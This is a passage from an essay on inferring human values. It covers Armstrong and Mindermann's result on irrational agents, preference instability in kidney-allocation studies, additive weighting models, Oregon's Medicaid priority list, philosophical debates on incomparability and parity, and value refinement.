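Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They explain a person's behaviour by a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is her "planner", which turns the reward function into a policy (what she would do in every situation) and so contains all her rationality, biases and habits. A pair fits if p(R) = π, where π is her actual policy. They assume the observer already knows π perfectly, so he can learn nothing more by watching her.

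Even then, for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

Take someone who always picks cake over fruit. At least three explanations fit perfectly.

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | How she chooses | What a helper should bring her |
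|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward | Cake |
| Perfectly irrational fruit-lover | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward | Fruit |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes cake regardless of reward | Either |

Armstrong and Mindermann construct the same three pairs for any behaviour. The explanations make identical predictions, so no experiment on her choices could tell them apart, but a helper who picks the wrong one may bring her exactly what she doesn't want. This risk can be measured by a policy's "regret", which is how far its total reward falls short of the best possible. A theorem from earlier work shows that, whatever policy an agent follows without knowing the true reward function, its regret is at least half of the worst possible on some reward function.

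Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out absurd ones, such as the fruit-lover who errs every time. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this using Kolmogorov complexity, the measure of program length that Yudkowsky applied to human values. Any pair that fits contains enough information to compute the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three pairs in the table needs only a program for the policy and a few extra lines, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever this program does", so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. A realistic account, on which she likes cake, worries about her health and gives in when she is tired, must also specify those details, so it is probably longer.

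A preference for simple explanations also can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. In any account that fits the person's behaviour, even the realistic one, someone can reverse the sign of every reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of its reward function. The behaviour stays the same, and the description grows by only a few characters.

These results assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Without that assumption, a language could be designed to make any chosen account the shortest. The claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture, supported mostly by qualitative argument. One reason to believe it is that a description of human bias would need a lot of detail. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for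 goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the result about reversed signs doesn't rely on the conjecture, and it would be enough to refute the appeal to simplicity.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

People still infer what others want all the time, and they often agree with each other about it. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how things ought to be.

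Several assumptions would settle what the woman in the cake example wants. If she is rational, or rational apart from random slips, she wants cake. If her sincere statements are a guide to what she wants, a researcher can ask her, and she may say that she wants fruit but can't resist cake. But talking is also behaviour, so treating her words as better evidence than her purchases is a further assumption. Researchers have also assumed that people have a particular weakness, such as giving too much weight to immediate pleasure, and estimated that weakness and people's preferences together.

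That last method depends on the modeller's judgement. Suppose she chooses fruit when she orders lunch a week ahead and cake when she is at the counter. A modeller who regards impatience as a bias will conclude that she really wants fruit. Another may think that people ordering in advance underestimate how much they will enjoy a treat, and conclude that she really wants cake. The two modellers agree about what she does but disagree about which of her choices to respect, and that is partly a disagreement about what is good for her.

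People's views on rationality vary too much to provide a neutral standard. In a 1974 study, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Maurice Allais's gambles, in which many people make choices that no utility function fits. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Modellers also have to decide in which circumstances a choice reveals someone's values. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts, records them buying the product and infers that they wanted it.

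Observing how a person reaches a decision might help reveal their values, but only if we can interpret what we observe. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she is likely to win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but her call fits both. If Alice were a computer program, a reader could see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it called when those chances were good or bad. But the reader would be relying on the names in the program to mean what they seem to mean, and brains have no such names.

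Inference may still be possible. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions about people's goals and errors would let the data determine the rest. Every method that produces an answer makes some assumptions about these, so their result is a reason to state them openly.

### Whether there is a settled preference to find

The argument so far assumes that the person has a fixed reward function, even if nobody can identify it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff questioned this in his 1991 essay "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?". Some researchers assume that people have a ready answer to almost any question about what they want. Others assume that people have settled views only on basic matters and work out the rest when asked. The first group may read too much into a response, and the second may read too little. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff,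 Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) argues that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation, so people have to construct specific preferences from more basic values.

Some of the best evidence for constructed preferences comes from gambling. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes an experiment that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other, a long shot, offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet was worth nine chips on average. People split about evenly when choosing between the two, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put the higher price on the long shot. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% still priced the long shot higher.

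Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, set out to discredit this finding. They drew up 13 objections, including the possibility that people behave oddly around psychologists, and designed experiments to address them, but the reversals persisted. Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic's explanation is that asking about price draws attention to the sums of money involved. In support of this, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when researchers replaced cash with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners.

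A reward function fitted to the choices would rate the two bets about equally, while one fitted to the prices would rate the long shot much higher. A modeller could treat the choices as genuine and the prices as biased, but Slovic points out that calling the long shot "overpriced" doesn't imply that choices show the true preference. The gamblers did value something, since presumably they all wanted more money rather than less. But they seem to have lacked a settled rate of exchange between a bigger prize and better odds, which is the kind of number a modeller needs to set weights.

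### The same moral question ten times

Moral choices might be more stable than choices about bets. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by repeating questions to people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional kidney patients and decided which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered. The researchers designed three of these to have an obvious answer and three to divide people.

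In the smaller of two studies, the patients differed in life gained from the transplant, number of children, past drinking and serious crimes. In the larger one, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. The analysis covered only participants who had answered at least half the questions, which left 19 of 30 in the smaller study and 52 of 82 in the larger.

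On the obvious pairs, people gave their own most frequent answer about 99% of the time. On the four pairs that divided people, they departed from it 10% to 14% of the time on average. (The paper's abstract gives a wider range, 10% to 18%.) Individuals ranged from never changing their answer to splitting their answers evenly. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study were consistent on all six pairs. At a 14% departure rate, a person's answers in two surveys on different days will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

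Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency, because people took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice. On one pair, these answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, against 9.1 for the usual choice. People also changed their answers more often when the two patients were close in priority, according to weights the researchers had estimated from each person's choices. The correlation between consistency and the gap in priority was 0.54 on the divisive pairs. Part of this correlation arises because the researchers estimated the weights partly from the same repeated answers. Still, noisy rationality predicts this pattern, so a person with fixed values could have produced it.

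Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. They trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models compared between people were trained on all of each person's sessions, and the extra data probably raised their agreement. Even for a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule without error, models from different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs, because a single session has too little data to determine a model precisely. The gap between 80% and 89% could come from changing priorities or from inconsistent answers in close cases.

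Either way, the wavering makes value learning harder. Close cases show most precisely where one consideration starts to outweigh another, but a single answer is least reliable in those cases. Some systems use active learning, in which a program picks the questions predicted to be most informative. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that its success depends on what the modeller assumes about people's preferences and on how much people's answers vary. Repeating questions would help reveal the variation. Letting people say they are undecided would also help, because someone who thinks two patients equally deserving may pick a different one each day without changing her mind. The participants were Americans recruited online who had nothing at stake, so doctors or patients might waver more or less.

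### How people explain their choices

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, a team that includes most of the same researchers, asked 20 members of the American public to reason aloud about such cases. They asked each participant which facts should affect who gets a kidney, and then presented three pairs of patients. They built the first pair around two facts that the participant had called relevant. The other two pairs came from the stability study, where many people had changed their answers to them.

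Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed the facts before weighing them. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it approached five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether one child suffers it or two. Four participants changed an opinion during the interview. One of them had said working hours should not matter, then found they were using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some of these said more information might change their decision. One participant chose a patient and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

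Many models of moral judgement are linear, like the housing office's formula, so every extra dependent counts for the same amount. Suppose someone thinks that having a dependent is worth five extra years of life and that further dependents add nothing. A linear model has to give the first dependent and later ones the same weight, and a compromise would be 2.5 years each. She would choose a patient with one dependent who would gain 10 years over a patient with none who would gain 14, but the model scores the second patient higher, by 14 points to 12.5. She would also choose a patient with one dependent who would gain 12 years over a patient with two who would gain 10, but the model again scores the second patient higher, by 15 to 14.5. More data on her choices would not fix this, because no single weight describes her rule.

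Some participants also reasoned in the way Dancy described, letting the importance of one fact depend on another. Two thought children should count only if the children or the patient were young. Another gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were similar in other respects. A modeller who knows about such rules can add them, for instance by recording only whether a patient has dependents. More flexible models can learn some of them from data, though Keswani and colleagues worry that people will not trust a model they can't understand. When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said weighing the factors matched their own approach best, but they could only say which factors mattered more, not give precise weights.

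Twenty interviews can show that a way of reasoning exists, but not how common it is. If even one person cares whether someone has dependents but not how many, a fixed amount per dependent doesn't describe everyone. But even in a random sample of the public, ten in 20 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 27% to 73%, and these participants were volunteers from an online panel. Their explanations may also differ from their real reasons. Some considerations are tacit, and a person who has to give reasons on the spot may state a tidier rule than the one she used. The four changes of opinion are also ambiguous, because a participant might have been discovering a view she already held or forming a new one.

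### What recent algorithms assume

Recent algorithms for learning "value systems" make their assumptions unusually explicit. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) divides the task into two steps. Experts first compare options by how well they serve each value, and the algorithm uses these comparisons to learn one reward function per value. It then infers from a person's choices how much weight she gives to each value.

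The running example is a choice between two roads. A short trip through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a slightly slower motorway trip scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability rates the city route at −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4. She takes the motorway, even though efficiency matters more to her and the city route is more efficient. An observer who considered only her most important value would wrongly predict that she would take the city route.

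To infer a person's weights from her choices, the method assumes that someone has already listed the relevant values and that everyone means roughly the same thing by them. It also assumes that her overall judgement is a weighted sum, and that she chooses rationally by that sum, with other motives at most breaking ties. The assumption of rational choice excludes the perfectly irrational fruit-lover. The weighted sum excludes the thresholds in the kidney interviews, unless the reward functions for the separate values already contain them.

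In simulations that satisfied these assumptions, the algorithm predicted preferences between routes with at least 95% accuracy, but it recovered the weights less reliably. One simulated driver gave three values weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, and the algorithm estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. It still predicted 95% of that driver's preferences, because the values were correlated and different weights often favoured the same route. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model's weights reflect what a person cares about, even when the model's assumptions hold.

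In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues extend the approach to whole societies by grouping people with similar weights. They assume that people nearly agree on what each value means, citing medicine as a field where they do, and they too tested the method on synthetic data. An earlier paper from the same team, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), concedes that this assumption may fail in multicultural societies. The groups found in that paper also partly reflected why people were travelling, for instance to shop or on business. Someone rushing to a meeting can look like someone who values efficiency above all, and the paper leaves separating goals from values to future work.

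Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest letting the weights vary with context, so that a driver who usually puts efficiency first could put sustainability first in crowded districts. This would allow for some of the conditional reasoning in the kidney interviews, but a person or another algorithm would have to decide which contexts to distinguish.

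## Can unlike values be put on one scale?

The housing office added up scores for overcrowding, income and illness, and the kidney models added up years of life and dependents. Both used what decision analysts call the additive model, which gives an option x the total value

V(x) = w₁·v₁(x₁) + w₂·v₂(x₂) + … + wₙ·vₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ is the option's level on the first attribute, v₁ converts that level into a score, and w₁ is the attribute's weight. The conversion need not be linear, so the model can represent thresholds like those in the kidney interviews.

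In an additive model, one attribute can't change how much the others matter. If two options are alike in some attributes, their ranking must not depend on what those shared levels are, a condition called mutual preferential independence. Suppose a woman looking for a flat would accept 20 extra minutes of commuting for another bedroom, but only five if the flat had a garden, because her children could play outside. She compares two flats, one with an extra bedroom and a commute ten minutes longer. If neither has a garden, she prefers the larger flat, and if both have one, she prefers the nearer flat. A garden adds the same amount to both totals, so it can't reverse their order, and no weights or scores will fit her preferences. A modeller who notices this can merge bedrooms and garden into one attribute, space for the children. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that some additive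 model fits a person's preferences if at least three attributes matter and the preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent in this sense.

### Weights depend on ranges

The question "How important is safety compared with cost?" can't be answered with a weight until someone says how much safety and how much cost are being compared. The next table shows what can go wrong. An analyst gives the first attribute a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4, and rescales each so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1.

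| Option | Raw scores | Rescaled, A and B only | Total | Rescaled, with C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 4) | (1, 0) | 0.60 | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| B | (6, 10) | (0, 1) | 0.40 | (0.6, 1) | 0.76 |
| C | (0, 4) | – | – | (0, 0) | 0 |

With only A and B available, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. When C is added, B wins by 0.76 to 0.6, although nobody's values have changed and nobody would choose C. This happens because C stretches the range of the first attribute from four points to ten while its weight stays at 0.6, so each raw point is worth 0.06 instead of 0.15. A point on the second attribute is still worth about 0.07, so a point on the first now trades for less than half as much of the second as it did before. To keep the old rate of exchange, the analyst would have to raise the first weight to about 0.79 and lower the second to 0.21, and A would win again.

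A weight that someone gives without a range in mind is hard to interpret, even if she is sincere and certain. Careful analysts therefore fix the ends of each scale in advance and ask about specific changes, such as whether going from the worst to the best level of safety matters more than going from the highest to the lowest cost.

### Oregon's priority list

In 1989 the state of Oregon set out to rank nearly all of medicine. Its Medicaid programme, which pays for poor people's health care, could not afford to cover everyone in need. The legislature wanted to cover more people and save money by dropping the least important treatments, so it created a Health Services Commission of 11 members, five of them doctors, to decide which those were. DiPrete and Coffman (2007), in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, recount the process from the inside, as members of the plan's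 staff. The commission paired each condition with a treatment and began by ranking the pairs on cost for each unit of benefit:

cost of treatment / (years the benefit lasts × (expected quality of life with treatment − expected quality without it))

Pairs with the lowest figures went to the top of the list.

To measure quality of life, the commission adapted an additive model from California, the Quality of Well-Being scale. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (1992), from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the model. Good health scores 1, death scores 0, and each symptom or limitation subtracts a fixed amount. Someone with a cough (0.257) who spends most of the day in bed (0.077) and can't do her main work (0.061) scores 0.605. A year in good health counts as one "well-year".

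The Californian researchers had estimated their weights by asking 866 San Diego residents to rate descriptions of people's health on a ten-point scale. These ratings measure how bad a condition seems to people, not what they would give up to avoid it, and the implied trades can be strange. Wearing glasses lowers a person's score by 0.101, so ten people who wear them for a year together lose slightly more than one person who loses a year of life. Oregon set its own weights from a telephone survey of 1,001 residents, who rated problems from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). The interviewers asked about symptoms one at a time and not in combination with limitations, so Oregon couldn't tell from the answers whether the losses really add up.

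Oregon released its first list, a ranking of about 2,000 procedures, in May 1990. Perry and Hotze (2011) note that under that ranking the state might have paid for tooth caps but not for emergency appendicitis surgery. Treatment for teeth misaligned by thumb-sucking ranked above treatments for very serious conditions. In CancerNetwork's *Oregon Implements Plan Using Prioritized List*, the commission's chairman, an accountant, called the list "disastrous" and recalled that the computer had put nappy rash near the top.

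Invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose a tooth cap costs $40 and improves quality of life by 0.1 for four years, which is 0.4 well-years. An operation costs $4,000 and saves a patient who then lives 40 years in good health, which is 40 well-years. Both cost $100 per well-year, so they rank equally. The formula treats capping 100 teeth as equal to saving one life, because each costs $4,000 and yields 40 well-years.

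All the commissioners, doctors and others alike, rejected the result. DiPrete and Coffman explain this by saying that the formula could measure the cost of remedying a condition but not how important it was to treat it. Many people think that no number of small benefits to others can outweigh the claim of someone in mortal danger. Bioethicists call a related idea, the duty to save identifiable people from death, the rule of rescue. The commissioners had not put such a principle in the formula, perhaps because quality of life seemed to cover it already, but they noticed it was missing when they saw the ranking. Deciding between the formula and the commissioners is itself a value judgement, since a defender of the formula could reply that their intuitions were wrong and that a budget spent by intuition buys fewer years of healthy life.

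Poor data may also have been to blame. The chairman said that cost-effectiveness figures did not exist for most treatments. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, compared the state's lists with published estimates. The 1990 list had a rank correlation of −0.08 with them, no better than a random order. The 1991 list, which the commission made after abandoning the formula, did better, at +0.39. The first list was therefore a poor test of cost-effectiveness as a principle. Better data might have moved appendicitis up, but under the formula enough capped teeth would still have equalled a life in value.

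For the 1991 list, the commission sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories. Treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery from an acute condition came first, maternity care second and infertility services fifteenth. Within each category, the commission ordered treatments by effectiveness and cost. This method needs no exchange rate between categories, because a higher category takes priority over a lower one. The commissioners then moved individual treatments "by hand" where the order still looked wrong. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in *OTA Releases Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992) that the ranking of the final 709 pairs depended on the commissioners' judgement, because the data on outcomes were inadequate.

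The federal government then objected to the values in the ranking. *Medicaid* (HHS, 1992), the federal health department's account of why it rejected Oregon's plan, held that the plan would have discriminated against disabled people. The lawyers worried that the survey had brought in the public's prejudices about disability. Even accurate weights would leave a related problem. Saving someone who will go on using a wheelchair yields fewer well-years than saving someone who won't, so it gets a lower priority. Oregon had to discard the survey and rank treatments only by whether they prevented death and what they cost. The commission's *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List* records that its members adjusted about 75% of the lines by hand after a computer had sorted them on those two criteria. Through these judgements, the commissioners brought back much of what the public had said at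 meetings and in the survey.

A new formula took effect in 2008. It multiplies a category weight (100 for maternity and newborn care, 40 for treating fatal conditions) by a sum of impact scores, by effectiveness and by the need for medical services. The impact score for healthy life lost runs from 0 to 10, and the others, such as suffering, run from 0 to 5. The scores have no explicit weights, but their ranges make a full swing in healthy life count twice as much as a full swing in suffering. The category weights came partly from a search for numbers that put most treatments where the commissioners thought they belonged, so the formula summarises their judgement more than it replaces it. The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) still includes a step for adjustments by hand. The list's role is now ending because the federal government has given the state until January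 1, 2027 to stop refusing treatments based on their rank (Oregon Health Authority, 2026).

### When neither option is better

Oregon's commissioners disagreed with a formula, but they still thought that treatments had a right order. Some philosophers think that some options have none. The Oxford philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, then anything better than one would be better than the other, so a slightly improved legal career, with a little more pay, say, would beat the musical one. That seems wrong too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the general form of this "small improvement argument":

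1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good either.

Raz concluded that such options are incomparable, meaning that no comparison between them holds. This goes further than saying that the values behind them are incommensurable. Two values might have no common unit and still be ranked, as the Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness.

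One objection is that people don't know enough. If the chooser knew exactly how both careers would turn out, she might see that music was better by a wide margin, and then a small rise in a lawyer's pay would not change which was better. John Broome has defended another objection, that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. A person who is borderline bald usually remains so after gaining one hair, and adding a little pay to the legal career may likewise leave it unsettled whether law is better. On this view it is neither true nor false that the musical career is better, whereas Raz thinks it is false. Broome's own argument relies on a principle that other philosophers have attacked with many counterexamples, but there is a simpler argument for the vagueness view. It explains hard cases without a new relation between values, because everyone already accepts that words are vague.

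Ruth Chang, also a philosopher at Oxford, accepts the argument's conclusion but denies that the options are incomparable. She thinks they can compare in a fourth way, by being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither was more creative, and their work differs too much for them to have been exactly equal. But imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang argues that one small step in a single respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Henrik Andersson objected in *Parity and Comparability* (2016) that the premise about small steps may beg the question. Someone who believes in incomparability thinks that comparability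 ends somewhere along such a series, and has no reason to grant that one small step can't end it.

### What choices reveal

Many economists consider this debate irrelevant, because people choose between unlike goods every day and reveal an exchange rate when they do. Suppose a road agency builds a $5 million barrier that should save one life, but declines to build a $20 million barrier that should also save one. It has then acted as if a life is worth between $5 million and $20 million, whether or not its officials would say so. An agency that refuses to name a figure still makes the trade-off, and its refusal may hide inconsistency. If it spends $50 million per life saved on one road and refuses to spend $5 million per life on another, it could save more people with the same money.

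This argument supports making trades explicit when a budget forces them, but it is weaker evidence that people have exchange rates before they choose. Each choice gives only an upper or lower limit on the rate, and limits from different choices can conflict, as the Las Vegas gamblers' choices and prices did. If the would-be lawyer takes up the clarinet, an observer might infer that she values creative work above the extra pay. To find out whether she has a definite exchange rate, he would have to vary the pay and see whether her choice switches at one point or wavers across a wide range.

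Raz also denied that refusing money for something always shows that a person values it at more than the sum offered. Someone offered money to leave her spouse for a month may be insulted, and Raz thought that regarding companionship and money as incommensurable is part of what it takes to have such a relationship. He didn't think companionship is worth more than any sum of money, a view that would make everyone who chooses the money irrational. An economist could point out that people accept jobs that take them away from home for a month. Raz's view is consistent with that example only if taking the job means something different from selling a month with one's spouse. A model that records only money and days apart can't represent that difference.

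### A set of utility functions

A modeller who drops completeness can still represent a person's preferences with a set of utility functions, provided those preferences satisfy the other conditions of expected utility theory, with a suitable version of continuity. The person prefers one option to another only when every function in the set agrees, and has no preference where the functions disagree.

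Suppose someone values security and creativity, and thinks any weight on security from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable, with the rest going to creativity.

| Career | Security | Creativity | Total, weight 0.4 | Total, weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Law, slightly improved | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Music | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Teaching | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

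The improved legal career beats the original on every weighting, but neither version beats music on all of them or loses to it on all of them. This matches Raz's example, but Broome could use the same table, treating each weighting as one way of making "better" precise. The table would also fit Wlodek Rabinowicz's proposal that two options are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either. The mathematics therefore does not favour any of these views.

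The modeller needs a new rule for choosing, since there may be no best option. The economist Amartya Sen suggested that a choice is justified if nothing available is better, which allows all three of law, music and teaching. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule is stricter and allows only options that come out best on at least one weighting. It excludes teaching, because on every weighting either law or music scores at least 0.55 and beats it.

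Either rule can leave someone worse off after a series of choices. A person with the improved legal career may swap it for music, since neither is better, and later swap music for the original legal career for the same reason. Each swap looked permissible, but together they leave her with a worse legal career than the one she started with. Defenders of completeness take this as a reason to settle on a single exchange rate. Broome answers that her first choice already commits her. If she later takes something worse than what she gave up, she must disown the earlier decision, and the puzzle arises only if she endorses both choices at once. A program could follow a version of this policy by storing the options it has turned down and rejecting any option worse than one of them.

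A set of functions can also give a firm answer where comparing outcomes one by one does not. Caspar Hare, a philosopher at MIT, considers a choice between two gambles like this. The first gives the improved legal career on heads and a slightly improved musical career on tails. The second gives the original musical career on heads and the original legal career on tails. However the coin lands, the first gamble's prize is not better than the second's. Yet the first has the higher expected value on every weighting, because it offers the same two careers at the same odds, each improved. The unanimity rule therefore favours the first gamble, and Hare reaches the same conclusion.

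### Machines that recognise hard choices

Chang thinks that her account of hard choices should change how engineers design AI. In a 2025 talk, Chang argued that current design makes two fundamental mistakes about human values, according to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. It pursues values through proxies that are not themselves values, and it assumes that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that a machine that makes decisions for people should be able to recognise when two options are on a par, and that people should then make the choice.

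People would make the choice by committing to one option. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang gives the example of choosing between philosophy and law. When the reasons on each side run out, a person can commit herself to philosophy, which gives her a new reason to be a philosopher. On this account, her commitment creates a reason rather than revealing a preference the machine had missed, so a perfect prediction of her choice would not replace it. If the housing office had such a system, the system might flag the choice between a badly overcrowded household and a seriously ill one as a hard case. The officials might then commit the office to putting illness first. The system would have to record this, or it would keep treating similar cases as hard.

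The proposal depends on hard choices being different from other difficult choices. Chang argues that the way the options relate rules out flipping a coin in a hard choice, but not when the options are incomparable or the difficulty comes from uncertainty or vagueness. This is plausible for placing a child in foster care, but a critic could say the high stakes explain the intuition, since a coin flip would seem just as wrong if officials were merely uncertain which home was better. The case for telling people about a hard choice holds either way, because a small improvement breaks an exact tie but not a hard choice. A machine that mistakes a hard choice for a tie will let trivial advantages decide serious matters.

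Building such a machine is difficult because it must first find the hard cases. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built on multi-objective optimisation, which pursues several goals without merging them, can't identify incommensurability. Such methods typically find the options that no other option beats on every goal, which is too broad a test. The legal career in the table, with 0.80 for security and 0.30 for creativity, doesn't beat a job with 0.81 and 0.05 on both goals, but few people would find the choice hard. A program with a single score could flag near-ties instead, but it would also flag pairs of almost identical options. The range of weights in the table works better, because the legal career scores higher than this job at every weight in the range. But someone has to decide that the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If it ran from 0 to 1, this easy choice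 would count as hard, and if it were a single weight, almost no choice would count as hard.

Wang adds a "resolution problem", the question of how an agent should settle a hard choice it has identified. Chang leaves that to people, which could take too long for a system making thousands of decisions a day. She calls recognising hard cases "a necessary fix" for alignment and concedes that it will be expensive. Her project to develop the approach has public funding from a British AI safety grant, according to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*. The need to recognise hard cases is clearest in systems that act on a ranking without asking anyone. A chatbot can tell a user that her choice of career is a hard one, but a reward model that gives each answer a single number can't record that two answers are on a par.

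### Looking for a better option

Some dilemmas disappear when a person looks at her options more closely. London and Mohseni (2025) model this process mathematically in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* and call it value refinement. A person divides a roughly described option into more specific versions and works out how much she values each.

Suppose a woman must decide whether to tell a friend that his novel is bad. She scores telling him at 8 for honesty and 4 for kindness, and keeping quiet at 3 and 6. To choose, she seems to need an exchange rate between honesty and kindness. Then she notices that there are at least two ways to tell him: bluntly at a party (7 for honesty, 1 for kindness), or by taking him through the problems in private (9 and 7). If she had assumed both were equally likely, her original scores of 8 and 4 were their averages. The private talk scores higher than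 every alternative on both values, so she can choose it whatever the exchange rate is.

London and Mohseni prove that a person with a single utility function can expect a strictly positive benefit from refining her best option, on two main assumptions. Her present valuation of the option must equal the average valuation she expects to have after refining it, so she doesn't expect reflection to make it look better or worse overall. She must also think it possible that the option's specific versions differ in value. The result follows because the rough option is worth a weighted average of its versions, and once she can tell them apart she can pick the best, which is worth more than the average whenever their values differ. The theorem assumes that reflection takes no effort. If each round takes the same effort and brings less benefit than the one before, she should stop when the next round's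 benefit isn't worth the effort.

The first assumption is hard to meet. The MBA students in the earlier studies left out about half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant, and people who overlook drawbacks will tend to overrate their options. An ideally rational person who knew she did this would already have lowered her valuations. Real people often haven't made this correction, so their present valuations are not reliable averages of their later ones. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that reflection will help them. It may still help, and perhaps more than the theorem implies, because it can correct the error.

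A second theorem concerns dilemmas like the one about the novel, in which each option is better on a different value. It states that refinement has some chance of revealing a version that is best on both values, which would make weights unnecessary. The theorem assumes that, for each value separately, the person's present valuation equals her expected later valuation, and that the outcomes she considers possible include a range of cases in which such a version exists. The result depends mostly on the second assumption, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem does not specify how likely success is, and London and Mohseni acknowledge that refinement may produce more options without resolving the conflict.

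They describe this as learning about one's values, but in the example the woman's concern for honesty and kindness stays the same while her list of options improves. Systems that advise people could help improve such lists today by suggesting specific alternatives before asking for weights. Oregon could have done something similar by looking for a cheaper operation before comparing operations with tooth caps. The method fails when describing the options more precisely doesn't remove the conflict. If two patients need the only available kidney, whoever allocates it still has to decide how to weigh one patient's extra years of life against the other's dependents.

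## How does the choice of variables carry the researcher's own values?

Before anyone can weigh a patient's years of life against her dependents, someone has to choose those attributes. A modeller usually does this before collecting any data, and the choice limits what people can express. Someone who thinks a kidney should go to whoever has waited longest can't say so in a study that leaves out waiting time. Philosophers of science have long argued about whether researchers can make such choices without relying on their own values.

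### How much evidence is enough

The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists rely on values even in the most technical part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Declaring a drug free of a lethal ingredient should take better evidence than declaring a batch of belt buckles free of defects.

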